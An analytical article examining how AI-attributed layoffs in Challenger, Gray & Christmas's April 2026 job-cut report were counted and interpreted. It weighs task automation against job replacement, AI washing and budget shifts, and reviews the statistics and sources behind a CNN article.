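# Task automation or job replacement: judging the AI layoff claims around the April 2026 Challenger report

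## The April 2026 layoff report and how it was read

Employers pay outplacement firms to help laid-off workers find new jobs, with coaching on résumés, interviews and the job search. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *What is Outplacement?* describes the service as "the last step in the employee experience". The Chicago firm has done this work for more than fifty years, but journalists and economists know it better for its monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce, sorted by the reason each employer gives.

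Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), published on 7 May 2026, put announced job cuts in April at 83,387, up 38% from March. Employers cited artificial intelligence for 21,490 of them, or 26%, more than for any other reason. Closings came next with 14,782, then cost-cutting with 12,912 and voluntary severance and buyouts with 9,295. AI had also been the top reason in March, when employers cited it for 15,341 of 60,620 cuts, according to Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise to 3-Month High* (2026).

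Other figures in the April report were less dramatic. Over the first four months of 2026, AI ranked third among the reasons given for cuts, with 49,135, behind market and economic conditions (53,058) and closings (52,187). Total cuts for those months were down by half from a year earlier. Most of that fall came from government, which had announced 282,227 cuts by April 2025 and 11,419 by April 2026. Excluding government, cuts fell by about 10%. Technology companies' cuts rose by a third over the four months, and their 33,361 cuts in April were two in every five announced that month.

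The figures have changed since then. AI's share of cuts reached 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) put November's total at 75,321 cuts. Employers attributed 28% of those to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But the main positions in the argument over what such figures mean had already taken shape in the fortnight after 7 May.

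### Tasks and jobs

Much of that argument depends on what "task" and "job" mean. A task is one activity within a job, such as writing code, reviewing it or drafting a credit memo. A job is the set of tasks that one worker is responsible for.

An accounts clerk might enter suppliers' invoices in the ledger, match them to orders, call suppliers when the figures disagree and prepare payments. Suppose her firm buys AI software that reads and enters the invoices. If she still does everything else, this is task automation, in which AI does some of a job's tasks and a person does the rest. If the software also takes over the matching, calls and payments, so that the firm no longer needs anyone in the job, it is job replacement.

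The distinction between task automation and job replacement gets harder to apply when there are several clerks. Suppose the firm has three, and each spent a third of the week entering invoices. The software frees as many hours as one clerk works, and the manager may decide that two people can cover the rest. One clerk then loses her job, although AI never did all of anyone's work. So task automation can lead to layoffs even when AI does only part of each job.

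An announced job cut is a position that an employer says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has left yet. An AI-attributed cut is an announced job cut that Challenger files under "Artificial Intelligence" based on the reason the employer gave. The 21,490 figure counts AI-attributed cuts. CME Group (2026), which operates futures exchanges, advises readers of its economic calendar to treat Challenger's series with caution.

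### Four readings of one figure

The simplest reading of the report is that AI now does the work of the people who were laid off. JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (2026), published the day after the report, came close to this reading. It called AI "the single largest reason American companies are eliminating jobs" and described a structural shift in how companies manage headcount. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) included a more cautious view from Ed Yardeni, president of Yardeni Research. He saw some evidence of AI-related job losses in government data, which showed 150,000 more layoffs in professional and business services in March than a year earlier, but he also thought AI could eventually create jobs. Neither article named a job that AI had taken over entirely.

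In *AI isn't actually 'taking' your job. Here's what's happening instead*, published by CNN on 10 May, Lisa Eadicicco disputed this picture, arguing that companies use AI to automate certain parts of jobs, then redesign the jobs around what only a person can do. Alexis Krivkovich, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told her that current technology fully automates very few jobs. The article's main example was software engineering, where AI writes more of the code but engineers still review it, design systems and decide what to build.

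In the CNN article, Eadicicco wrote that employers had cut thousands of jobs while working out what AI can do, and that AI was contributing to job losses even if it "likely isn't taking over full roles". She disputes the replacement reading's account of how those jobs are lost. Her account fits the firm in the example above that finds it can manage with two clerks.

Some of the people who had made the most alarming forecasts were also moving toward this view. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Soon after the April count, the writer Cal Newport reported that Amodei was now saying AI would replace large parts of existing jobs rather than whole jobs.

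A third group doubted whether the layoffs were correctly attributed to AI. AI washing means blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened without it. CBS reported on 7 May that unnamed "skeptics" questioned whether AI was "the sole cause" of job losses. That claim is milder than the charge of AI washing that people often attribute to them. A layoff caused by both AI and falling sales is not AI washing if it would not have happened without AI.

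Others said outright that companies were blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in February that "there's some AI washing" and also "some real displacement by AI", in an interview that Fortune (2026) revisited in early May. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, told the magazine that companies were using AI to explain away weak margins and revenue. Greg Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, gave a motive in CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026), published on 22 May. He said that investors generally dislike layoffs, but that a layoff presented as part of an AI strategy sounds like good news to them.

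The remaining reading came from Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm that counts the layoffs. He said in the April report that technology companies were often citing "AI spend and innovation" when they announced cuts. Whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, he said, "the money for those roles is". He meant that money once spent on staff pay was going to AI instead, for things like data centres, chips and software. On this reading, a worker can lose her job because her employer moves the money for her pay to AI, even if AI does none of her tasks.

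Meta is the clearest case from those weeks. On 29 April its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that a leaner company would help "offset the substantial investments we're making" (HR Dive, 2026). Meta began laying off 8,000 people on 20 May. One of them, product designer Andrew Tran, told CBS News he didn't believe AI had directly replaced his role. Ken Matos, an organisational psychologist at the hiring platform HiBob, described the general pattern as companies "moving labor dollars into tech investment", and hoped the money would move back once the technology was in place.

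This is easy to confuse with AI washing, because in both cases the software isn't doing the worker's job. The difference is whether the layoff would have happened without the AI spending. If Meta would have kept Tran if it had spent less on AI, then he lost his job because of AI, and an announcement that mentioned AI was accurate. It would mislead only readers who took it to mean that AI now designs the products.

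### What the headlines did with it

Reporters worked from the same press release, and most quoted the same remark from Andy Challenger. Their headlines still differed, often by one verb.

CBS News's headline on 7 May called AI "a top cause of layoffs". That is a claim about what happened inside companies, and it favours the replacement reading, though it would also fit the budget reading. The article's first sentence was more careful, describing AI as the leading reason that companies "cite". Two days later, The Hill's headline, *Companies name AI as top reason for job cuts* (2026), stayed closest to what Challenger had counted, which was the reasons employers gave. The article then opened with companies citing AI "as justification for layoffs", which sounds more suspicious.

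The Independent's *Companies blame AI for deep job cuts* (2026) went in the opposite direction, with a stronger claim in the text than in the headline. The word "blame" leaves open the possibility that companies are faulting AI unfairly, which would be AI washing. The opening sentence called AI "the leading driver of job cuts", though still as a reason given by the companies. CNN's headline was the only one of the four to reject a reading outright. It put "taking" in quotation marks, said that AI was not doing it, and said that the article would explain what was happening instead.

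Business Report's *AI isn't crushing the labor market* (2026), which summarised an article in The Wall Street Journal, addressed the separate question of how widely the damage had spread. Its full headline added "as long as you don't work in tech", a claim that is compatible with any of the four readings.

None of these headlines mentioned a shift in spending from labour to AI. The CBS and Independent articles included Andy Challenger's remark, usually some way down, and CBS added that some technology firms say they are making this shift. A person who read only the headlines would have seen a dispute between "AI is causing layoffs" and "AI isn't taking your job", and would not have learned that a company can lay people off to pay for AI that does none of their work.

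CBS News and JBizNews both misprinted April's total of 83,387 as 88,387. The error is clear from the arithmetic, because 21,490 is 26% of the correct total but only 24% of the wrong one. JBizNews also called April the third-highest month for job cuts since 2009, but Challenger was comparing April only with other Aprils. January 2026 had more cuts, at 108,435.

### Sorting one cut into one reading

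The four readings are compatible, because no single one has to explain all 21,490 cuts. Altman's remark allowed for two of them at once. A single announcement could include cuts of all four kinds: customer service agents whose work a chatbot now does, engineers whose team can manage with fewer people, recruiters whose salaries will go towards computing power, and staff in a struggling division that the company would have closed anyway.

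The loss of a single job can have more than one cause. In the April report, for example, chemical companies had announced 4,975 cuts so far in 2026. Andy Challenger said AI was the main reason they gave, but foreign competition was "also at play". Classifying those cuts would require knowing which of the two would have been enough by itself.

The accounts clerk could lose her job under any of the four readings, and the one-line announcement would be the same each time. To tell which reading fits a particular cut, a reader needs to know what the person did and whether AI already does it, since an employer may cut staff in the expectation that software will be ready next year. If AI does only part of the work, the reader also needs to know who does the rest. The employer's sales, earlier hiring and other problems help show what it would have done without AI. It also matters whether the saved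 salaries went into AI and whether the employer needed them for that.

| Reading | Does AI now do the clerk's work? | Would she have lost the job without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Yes, everything the firm still needs done | No |
| AI automates tasks and the firm redraws the jobs | Only the invoice entry; two other clerks share the rest | No |
| The firm relabels an ordinary layoff (AI washing) | No, or too little to matter | Yes, because orders have fallen |
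| Payroll money moves to AI spending | No; colleagues do it, or it goes undone | No, the firm wanted her salary for its AI budget |

Employers seldom volunteer answers to the questions at the top of those columns. The first is easier to answer, because the second is about something that never happened, and even a candid employer might not be sure. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that by October both Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data firm Lightcast were saying that a layoff plan must name the work that AI changes. An outsider can check a claim about invoice entry, for example, but an announcement that mentions only "AI" could belong in any row.

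All four readings also concern people who already had jobs. Daniel Keum, who teaches management at Columbia Business School, told CBS News in May that AI was affecting employment mainly through reduced hiring, especially of junior workers. A position that an employer decides not to fill is not an announced job cut, so the 21,490 figure would not include it.

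## Reading the Challenger count

Challenger publishes tables every month but no full account of how it compiles them. Its reports for March, May, July and August 2026 have no section on method, but they do contain footnotes, remarks about particular employers and, in the July report, an explanation of how the firm classified two sets of layoffs. Together with the tables, these show most of the steps between a company's announcement and a figure like 21,490.

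### From an announcement to a number

Challenger first has to find the announcements, some of which are in companies' own documents. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), most of the month's technology cuts came from a workforce reduction that Dell had disclosed in its annual filing. Unions and newspapers supply other details.

State governments seem to be another source. CME Group (2026) says the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, which receive advance notice of large layoffs under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. The Conference Board's *WARN advance notice layoffs indicate job loss ahead* (2023) explains that the law requires most companies with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice. CME Group also calls the count "basically a rehash of the weekly jobless claims report", which is wrong.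 Jobless claims come from people who have applied for unemployment benefits, so they can't include announced cuts that won't take effect until 2030.

Challenger takes the number of job cuts from the employer. Oracle reportedly began laying people off in late March but had not released a total, so the March report mentioned the layoffs without a figure. When an employer gives a range, or spreads its cuts over several years, "Challenger records the announced figure", according to a footnote in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). The firm does not explain which end of a range it uses.

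The announced figure can include job cuts that involve no layoffs. An employer may be cancelling vacancies or planning to let its workforce shrink as people leave, and CME Group notes that the count does not separate this kind of attrition from layoffs. The count also includes some workers who accept early retirement or a buyout. In April, buyouts and voluntary severance made up 11% of the total. Some announced cuts never happen because circumstances change. EconoFact's *Fact Check* (2025) confirmed that October 2025 had the most announced cuts of any October since 2003, but cautioned that the number of actual layoffs may differ.

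The count also leaves out jobs that an employer eliminates in small batches over a long period. The accounts clerk in the earlier example, whose firm went from three clerks to two, would almost certainly not be in it.

Finally, Challenger has to assign cuts to a particular month, which may not be the month in which anyone leaves. An annual filing like Dell's covers the company's past year, so some of the workers in March's total may have left long before March. Other cuts are years away. In the November report, Blumenfeld wrote that Procter & Gamble planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If Challenger followed its own footnote, it counted the whole reduction when it was announced, although some of those jobs may last another three years.

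### One reason for each cut

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) also divides the year's cuts among 24 reasons, from AI (87,714 cuts) down to natural disasters (36). The table below lists the largest reasons, along with automation, which accounts for few cuts.

| Reason | Cuts announced, January to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 87,714 |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 69,645 |
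| Closing | 66,733 |
| Restructuring | 52,249 |
| Contract Loss | 37,059 |
| Cost-Cutting | 32,659 |
| Acquisition/Merger | 11,989 |
| Voluntary Severance/Buyouts | 9,819 |
| Technological Update (automation) | 1,353 |
| Fifteen other reasons | 28,535 |
| Total | 397,755 |

The lines add up to exactly 397,755, which is also the number of cuts that employers announced in those five months. The figures for May alone add up to that month's total of 97,006. If Challenger had counted a cut under every reason the employer gave, cuts with two reasons would appear twice and the lines would add up to more than the total. So each cut has only one reason in the table. (The tables for July and August add up in the same way.)

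Employers often give more than one reason, however. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), Procter & Gamble named AI "among the reasons" for its plan, and the insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Challenger then has to choose one reason, or perhaps divide the cuts among several. Even when every employer is honest, the AI count can be too high if Challenger files all of a company's cuts under AI when some would have happened anyway, or too low if it files them all under restructuring when AI caused some.

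Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) explains how the firm handled two announcements that month. In one, Visa said it was cutting 7% of its staff to become more efficient, with AI changing how the work is done. Challenger considered this straightforward and filed the cuts under AI.

Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, was harder to classify. It had eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses worked in utilization review, checking whether patients' care was necessary and whether insurance should cover it. The New York State Nurses Association said the hospital was replacing them with AI, a description hospital leaders called "misleading" in a Gothamist article. Datavant advertises its AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger put the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly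 AI)".

On the facts in the July report, Montefiore looks more like job replacement than Visa does. The hospital brought in software and eliminated the positions of people in a specific job, while Visa described how AI would change its work in general. Yet the AI total includes Visa's cuts and not Montefiore's, because Visa named AI more clearly. As Human Resources Director notes, Challenger counts the reasons employers give and does not verify them.

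Challenger uses the "possibly AI" label when a company gives new technology as its main reason and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts. May's table has a separate line for "Technological Update (automation)". Challenger does not define it, but it presumably covers machinery and software that the employer did not describe as AI. All 1,353 cuts on that line came in January and February, and the total had not grown by the end of August.

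Employers may also have become more willing to name AI. In the report on 2025, Blumenfeld listed 20,219 cuts as "possibly AI" and 54,836 as AI. By the end of August 2026, the only cuts listed as "possibly AI" that year were the jobs of the 12 Montefiore nurses. Andy Challenger said in July that companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it".

If he is right, some of the increase in AI-attributed cuts since 2025 comes from employers announcing them more plainly, with no change in what AI was doing. Counting all 20,219 of the "possibly AI" cuts as AI cuts would raise the 2025 figure to 75,055, about half of the 142,393 that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. So a shift between those two categories cannot explain most of the increase, although employers could also have started to say "AI" where they once said "restructuring".

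Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts only since 2023, so when it called May's AI figure the highest ever recorded, it was comparing about three and a half years of data. Job cuts made because of AI in 2022 would be listed under another reason.

### The arithmetic for April

AI accounted for 21,490 of the 83,387 cuts announced in April, or 26%. For the first four months of the year, it accounted for 49,135 of 300,749 cuts, or 16%. The four-month share was lower because AI accounted for only 13% of cuts in the first quarter.

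The ranking also depended on the period. AI was the top reason for job cuts in April but only third for the year so far, so a headline calling it the top reason was correct only for April. After May's 38,579 cuts, AI ranked first for both the month and the year to date.

The four-month total halved from 2025 to 2026 mainly because government job cuts fell. In early 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting the federal workforce, and in March 2025 alone, government accounted for 216,915 of the 275,240 cuts Challenger recorded. The total through April 2026 was about 301,700 lower than a year earlier, and government accounted for nine-tenths of that difference.

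The federal cuts also lowered AI's share in 2025 by enlarging the total. AI accounted for about 5% of all cuts that year, and would have accounted for 6% without the 293,753 cuts that Blumenfeld attributed to "DOGE Actions". So the federal cuts explain why the total halved, but very little of why AI's share rose from 5% to 16%.

A comparison with 2024 avoids most of this problem. Employers announced 385,859 cuts in the first five months of 2024 and 397,755 in the same months of 2026, an increase of 3%. AI became the leading reason for job cuts in 2026 while total announced cuts were about the same as in 2024.

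### Errors in the coverage

The 26% is a share of positions cut, but FOX 10 Phoenix's *April job cuts up nearly 40%* (2026) reported that roughly 26% of companies had cited AI as the reason for their layoffs. Suppose ten companies announce 1,000 cuts in total, and the only one that cites AI is cutting 260 positions. AI is then the stated reason for 26% of the cuts, but only 10% of the companies cited it.

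Challenger's wording may have encouraged this mistake. In July, for example, the firm wrote that employers had cited AI in 112,713 "job cut announcements" so far that year, but that figure counts positions, and the number of announcements is far smaller.

The FOX article also presented several year-to-date totals as April totals. It reported that chemical companies had cut 4,975 jobs in April, but that was the total for January to April, and the April figure was 101. It made the same mistake with industrial goods manufacturers, listing 7,799 planned cuts when they had announced 879 that month.

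The CBS News article misprinted April's total as 88,387 instead of 83,387. Adding the correct figure to the first quarter's 217,362 gives 300,749, the total that Challenger published for the first four months. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, used the same wrong total in a piece about Challenger's method and calculated AI's share as 24.3%, while Challenger had reported 26%. The misprint explains this gap, which the site suggested might arise because Challenger leaves out some categories before calculating the percentage or rounds in an unusual way.

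In January 2026, Challenger corrected an error in its report for November 2025, which had compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve months of 2024. The correction raised the reported increase in job cuts from 54% to 62%.

### Month by month to November

| 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 7,600 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | about 4,700 | 48,307 | about 10% |
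| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Most of these figures come from Challenger's monthly reports, including the one for June (Blumenfeld). The January and February AI figures are estimates. Employers attributed 12,304 cuts to AI across the two months. AI's 7% share of January's cuts puts about 7,600 of those in January and the rest in February. September's figures are the year's totals minus the other months.

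The AI figures for October and November come from Human Resources Director, which took them from Challenger's 3 December report. They are consistent with Challenger's earlier count of 71,825 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to the end of 2025. Adding the 142,393 for 2026 gives 214,218, the running total Human Resources Director reported.

AI's share of job cuts and the number of cuts attributed to AI can move in opposite directions. Between June and July, the number fell from 14,029 to 10,970, but the share rose from 31% to 33% because cuts for other reasons fell faster. A July headline about AI's growing share of layoffs would have been accurate, even though employers attributed fewer cuts to AI than in June.

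From May to July, the AI figures were very close to the total number of cuts at technology companies, which announced 38,242 cuts in May, 15,503 in June and 9,867 in July. The two counts differ because some technology cuts had other reasons and some companies in other industries named AI. In May, financial technology firms announced 5,731 cuts and attributed most of them to AI. But AI-attributed cuts largely followed technology layoffs down over the summer. In August, AI dropped to fourth among the reasons for cuts, after five months as the most cited.

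In November, by contrast, technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts, but employers overall attributed 20,992 to AI. Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest on record. Market and economic conditions were still the leading reason, as they had been since September, with employers attributing 25,107 cuts to them.

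One or two large employers could account for much of a swing like this. Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025) reported that nearly 450 companies announced layoff plans in October 2025, the most in any month that year. They announced 153,074 cuts, an average of about 340 per company, but some announcements are many times larger. In August 2026, nearly all of the 4,113 cuts in telecommunications came from a single restructuring.

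AI-attributed cuts had already come in bursts in 2025. Employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI that October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025). That was more than half of the AI total for the year. The figure was about 6,300 in November and 142 in December.

One large layoff can change both AI's share of a month's job cuts and its rank among the stated reasons. If a company had announced a layoff of 8,000 people in October 2026, the size of the one Meta began in May, and named AI as the reason, AI's share for the month would have been 18% instead of 3%. In April, AI led closings by 6,708 cuts, so it would not have ranked first if one layoff of 8,000 had been counted under another reason instead of AI.

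Procter & Gamble's plan may have had this kind of effect in November. Challenger did not publish the number of cuts it recorded for the company, but its state figures give some indication. Challenger lists each cut under the location of the layoff or the company's headquarters, and Procter & Gamble is based in Cincinnati, Ohio. Blumenfeld reported 15,790 cuts in Ohio in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger recorded most of the company's planned reduction in Ohio and attributed it to AI, one plan that runs until 2030 could account for more than half of November's AI-attributed cuts.

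AI-attributed cuts fell by 97% between May and October, then rose more than sixteenfold by November. These swings are too large to reflect changes in how much work AI can do. They more likely reflect the timing of a few big announcements and changes in how employers explained them. Some of the movement may also be seasonal, since Challenger does not adjust its figures for the time of year.

Combining months helps only partly, because AI's share of cuts still varied by quarter: 13% in the first, 33% in the second and 14% in the third. For 2026 as a whole, the 21% for January to November is a better guide than any single month, although a third of the year's cuts in Procter & Gamble's industry came in November.

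## Checking the evidence in the CNN article

Challenger counts the reasons employers give for job cuts, and those reasons rarely reveal whether AI took over someone's whole job or only part of it. Eadicicco took up that question in her CNN article of 10 May 2026. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Current technology can fully automate very few jobs.
2. The work that it can automate is scattered in pieces across many different jobs.
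3. Companies therefore use AI for parts of jobs and redesign the jobs around what only a person can do.
4. So although AI contributes to job losses, it probably isn't taking over full roles.

She supports the first three steps with an estimate from McKinsey, surveys by Microsoft, Google and Stack Overflow, a consulting firm's claim about its clients, and comments from six people. The figures describe what technology could do, how many people use it, or how much more those people produce with it, but none describes a job that a company eliminated.

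### McKinsey's 57%

Alexis Krivkovich of McKinsey told CNN that AI is technically capable of automating 57% of work-related activities. The number comes from *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote for McKinsey's research institute. The report estimated that existing technologies could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US work hours. This is a share of hours, not of activities as CNN reported, and the two can differ because some activities take up far more of the working week than others.

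To get the estimate, the McKinsey team used government databases to break about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities. They looked at how people do each activity now to work out which capabilities it requires and at what level. Then they compared those requirements with what machines can do, including machines demonstrated only in a laboratory. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on what machines could technically automate. Yee and colleagues call it "not a forecast of job losses" and write that adoption may take decades.

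The 57% also covers more than AI. Robots account for 13 percentage points and "agents" for the other 44. The McKinsey team uses "agents" to mean any machines that do nonphysical work, with or without AI, though the word usually means AI systems that carry out work in several steps with little supervision.

For someone with a desk job, however, the 57% figure is probably too low. Nonphysical work makes up 65% of US work hours, and agents could do about two-thirds of it, or 44% of all work hours. The 57% figure is also the more cautious of two estimates, the other being 65%.

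A bigger problem is that an average doesn't show how many whole jobs machines could do. Across 100 jobs with equal hours, the average would be 57% whether machines could do 57% of the work in every job or all of the work in 57 jobs and none in the other 43. They could fully automate no jobs in the first case and 57 in the second. Eadicicco's second premise therefore depends on how the automatable hours are distributed across jobs. Krivkovich described those hours to CNN as "pieces and parts" of various jobs.

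Her own report gives a more uneven picture, with about 40% of US jobs in the occupations with the most automatable work and a third in occupations that would remain largely human. Software developers, accountants and lawyers are in the first group, in a category where agents could do most of the work. This fits poorly with the CNN article, which uses software engineering as its main example of a job that AI does only in part.

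Even in these occupations, the McKinsey team expected that people would still have to guide, supervise and check the machines. That supports Krivkovich's claim that very few jobs can be automated entirely. But some workers in these occupations could still lose their jobs, because supervising a task may take fewer people than doing it.

Radiology is the report's best example for Eadicicco's side. Employment of radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI got better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models to help analyse images. These examples show that employers can automate tasks and still hire, at least where demand for the work is growing.

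### What the surveys counted

Eadicicco cited two surveys to show how far AI had spread among software engineers. One, from Google, found that 90% of technology workers use AI in their jobs. This figure, published in September 2025 in *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025), came from a survey of nearly 5,000 people by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. According to *Google DORA Research* (Crouse, 2025), the respondents included product managers, security staff and quality assurance staff as well as engineers.

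Respondents spent a median of two hours a day working with AI. Salva wrote that 65% relied on it "heavily", but more than half of that group had chosen the answer "a moderate amount". And 30% trusted AI only a little or not at all, which fits Eadicicco's point that engineers still have to review its output.

The other figure came from Stack Overflow (2025), which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers. CNN correctly reported that 84% of respondents used AI tools to develop software or planned to. About 79% already used them, and 47% used them every day. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, because Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

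Neither percentage shows which tasks AI took over. Suppose one accounts clerk asks a chatbot to polish an email to a supplier once a month, and another no longer enters invoices because software does it. Both use AI at work, so a survey that measured only whether people use AI would count them the same way.

Stack Overflow also asked developers which parts of their work they gave to AI. Its percentages work out to about 1,900 people who said AI did most of their code writing and 12,400 who said it did some. About 14,900 had no plans to use it for committing and reviewing code, and 19,200 had no plans to use it for deploying and monitoring software. These answers support Eadicicco's argument better than the 84% she quoted, because they show developers handing over one task while keeping others.

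These answers were already dated when her article appeared. Stack Overflow published *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) in July 2025. The share of respondents who used AI agents at work every day rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

The amount of code that AI writes seems to have grown just as quickly. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) describes a survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from 28% a year earlier. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* warns that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill out a survey about it. That could inflate both figures, but it is a less obvious explanation for the doubling.

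Eadicicco used Microsoft's survey for a different purpose, to say that most companies had not yet adjusted their metrics and incentives to the way AI is changing work. For Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), a research firm surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers between February and April 2026, 2,000 in each of ten countries. The firm excluded anyone who never used AI at work.

The survey measured workers' impressions of their employers, not company policies. Only 13% said their employer rewarded them for reinventing their work with AI even if they missed their targets, and 26% said their leaders were clearly and consistently aligned on AI. Everyone in the sample worked full-time or was self-employed, so the survey excluded anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

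If those impressions are accurate, they weaken the third premise. Eadicicco wrote that business leaders were recalibrating jobs around the work that only people can do. But if most companies haven't changed how they measure and reward that work, many probably haven't redesigned the jobs either. Some may be cutting staff first and planning to redesign jobs later.

### Who was speaking

| Witness | Position | What they told CNN | What their employer sells |
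|---|---|---|---|
| Alexis Krivkovich | Senior partner, McKinsey | Current technology fully automates very few jobs | Management advice |
| Nitin Seth | Cofounder, Incedo | Clients gain at least 20% to 25% in productivity without cutting staff to match | Digital services and consulting |
| Boris Cherny | Head of Claude Code, Anthropic | The idea of software engineering will start to go away in 2026 | AI models and a coding tool |
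| Sujata Sridharan | Software engineer, most recently at Bolt | The job now depends more on judging code and solving problems | Financial technology |
| Dan Priest | Chief AI officer, PwC US | He sees no mass layoffs at most companies | Accounting and consulting |
| Umesh Ramakrishnan | Cofounder, Kingsley Gate | AI's effect "starts at the bottom, and it keeps going up" | Executive recruitment |

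Four of the six people in the article work for companies that sell AI or advice on how to use it. Sridharan is the only one included to describe her own working day, and she is one engineer with about ten years' experience.

Consultants have a commercial reason to like the idea that AI changes most jobs but replaces few, because a company that believes it may pay for help redesigning its jobs. Krivkovich has presented the 57% research to executives at a McKinsey event. On the event's page, *Agents, robots, and us*, McKinsey promises "substantial value" to organisations that rethink roles and workflows.

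Companies that sell workforce software can benefit in the same way. Less than two weeks after the CNN article, Palsule (2026) wrote in *I've led companies through every major tech disruption* that AI was "primarily eliminating tasks, not jobs" and advised employers to make "workforce intelligence" their operating system. He is chief executive of Cornerstone, which has a workforce intelligence platform, and he drew part of his evidence from that platform.

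None of this makes the claim false. People who sell AI also have a reason to exaggerate how much labour it saves, so their interests are mixed. In a report that is otherwise very optimistic about AI at work, Microsoft wrote that some jobs "will go away."

A more practical problem is that much of the evidence comes from the same source. Krivkovich supplied the first premise, and the second rests largely on her description of research she co-wrote. Readers could easily mistake the two for an expert's opinion and a separate statistic that confirms it.

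Seth's figure is the weakest in the article because Eadicicco wrote only that he "claims" the gain, and gave no study, client or measure of productivity to support it. Even if true, the claim is only that Incedo's clients don't reduce staff "at the same scale", so they may still cut some jobs. Seth said that a company can't take a quarter of each of four people and make one person, but that depends on whether it can divide their work differently.

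### From "not the whole job" to "not your job"

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, partly because "job" has two meanings. Krivkovich was talking about kinds of work, such as accounting or software engineering, but a reader who sees "your job" in a headline thinks of her own position. A company can keep employing software engineers for decades and still lay off a third of them this year.

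The word "few" causes a similar problem. More than 150 million people work in the United States, and employers had attributed 49,135 job cuts to AI by the end of April, or fewer than one job in 3,000. Even if AI had completely taken over all of those jobs, the claim that AI could fully automate very few jobs would still have been true.

Employers also don't choose jobs to cut at random. If some positions consist almost entirely of work that AI can do, a company would probably eliminate those first. Findings about the average job may therefore not hold for the jobs that companies cut.

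Eadicicco does not rule out job losses from AI. She cites the 49,000 cuts attributed to AI and names Block, Coinbase and Cloudflare among companies that cut staff. Block and Coinbase both spoke of smaller teams or faster engineers, which is how task automation would lead to layoffs. Her conclusion that AI "likely isn't taking over full roles" is a reasonable guess about companies like these, but she had no list of the positions they eliminated and no account of who or what now does the work.

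The headline, *AI isn't actually 'taking' your job*, goes further than her evidence, since an engineer can lose her job to task automation too.

The article also omits another way to lose a job, which Cherny described later that month in Platformer's interview *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. His team's manager, who hadn't written code in 15 years, was coding again with AI, and the product manager and designer were coding too. If colleagues in other roles can take on an engineer's coding, a company might need fewer engineers even though AI doesn't do anyone's entire job. Cherny did not say this had happened at Anthropic, and he said the team there was hiring engineers as quickly as it could.

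### The predictions in December 2026

Cherny's comment about software engineering is the easiest prediction in the article to check because he gave it a deadline, though his wording varied. In February, he said on Lenny's Podcast that by the end of the year "the title software engineer is going to start to go away", with "builder" replacing it (Fortune, 2026). In March, he told CNN that "the idea of software engineering" would start to go.

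By the Platformer interview in May, he was predicting that 100 times more people would write code, or use agents to write it, although he doubted that anyone would call them engineers. He expected some companies to need fewer engineers because each would get more done, and others to need many more because they could take on more projects.

In the same interview he qualified his best-known remark, that coding is "solved". He said he meant the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple programs, and that AI still made mistakes on the large, complicated ones that customers such as NASA maintain. Typing code had once taken up perhaps half of his day, and he had spent the rest planning, debugging and talking to users.

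With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the title is still in common use. US listings for software development jobs have risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, according to Tech Times UK's October article *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

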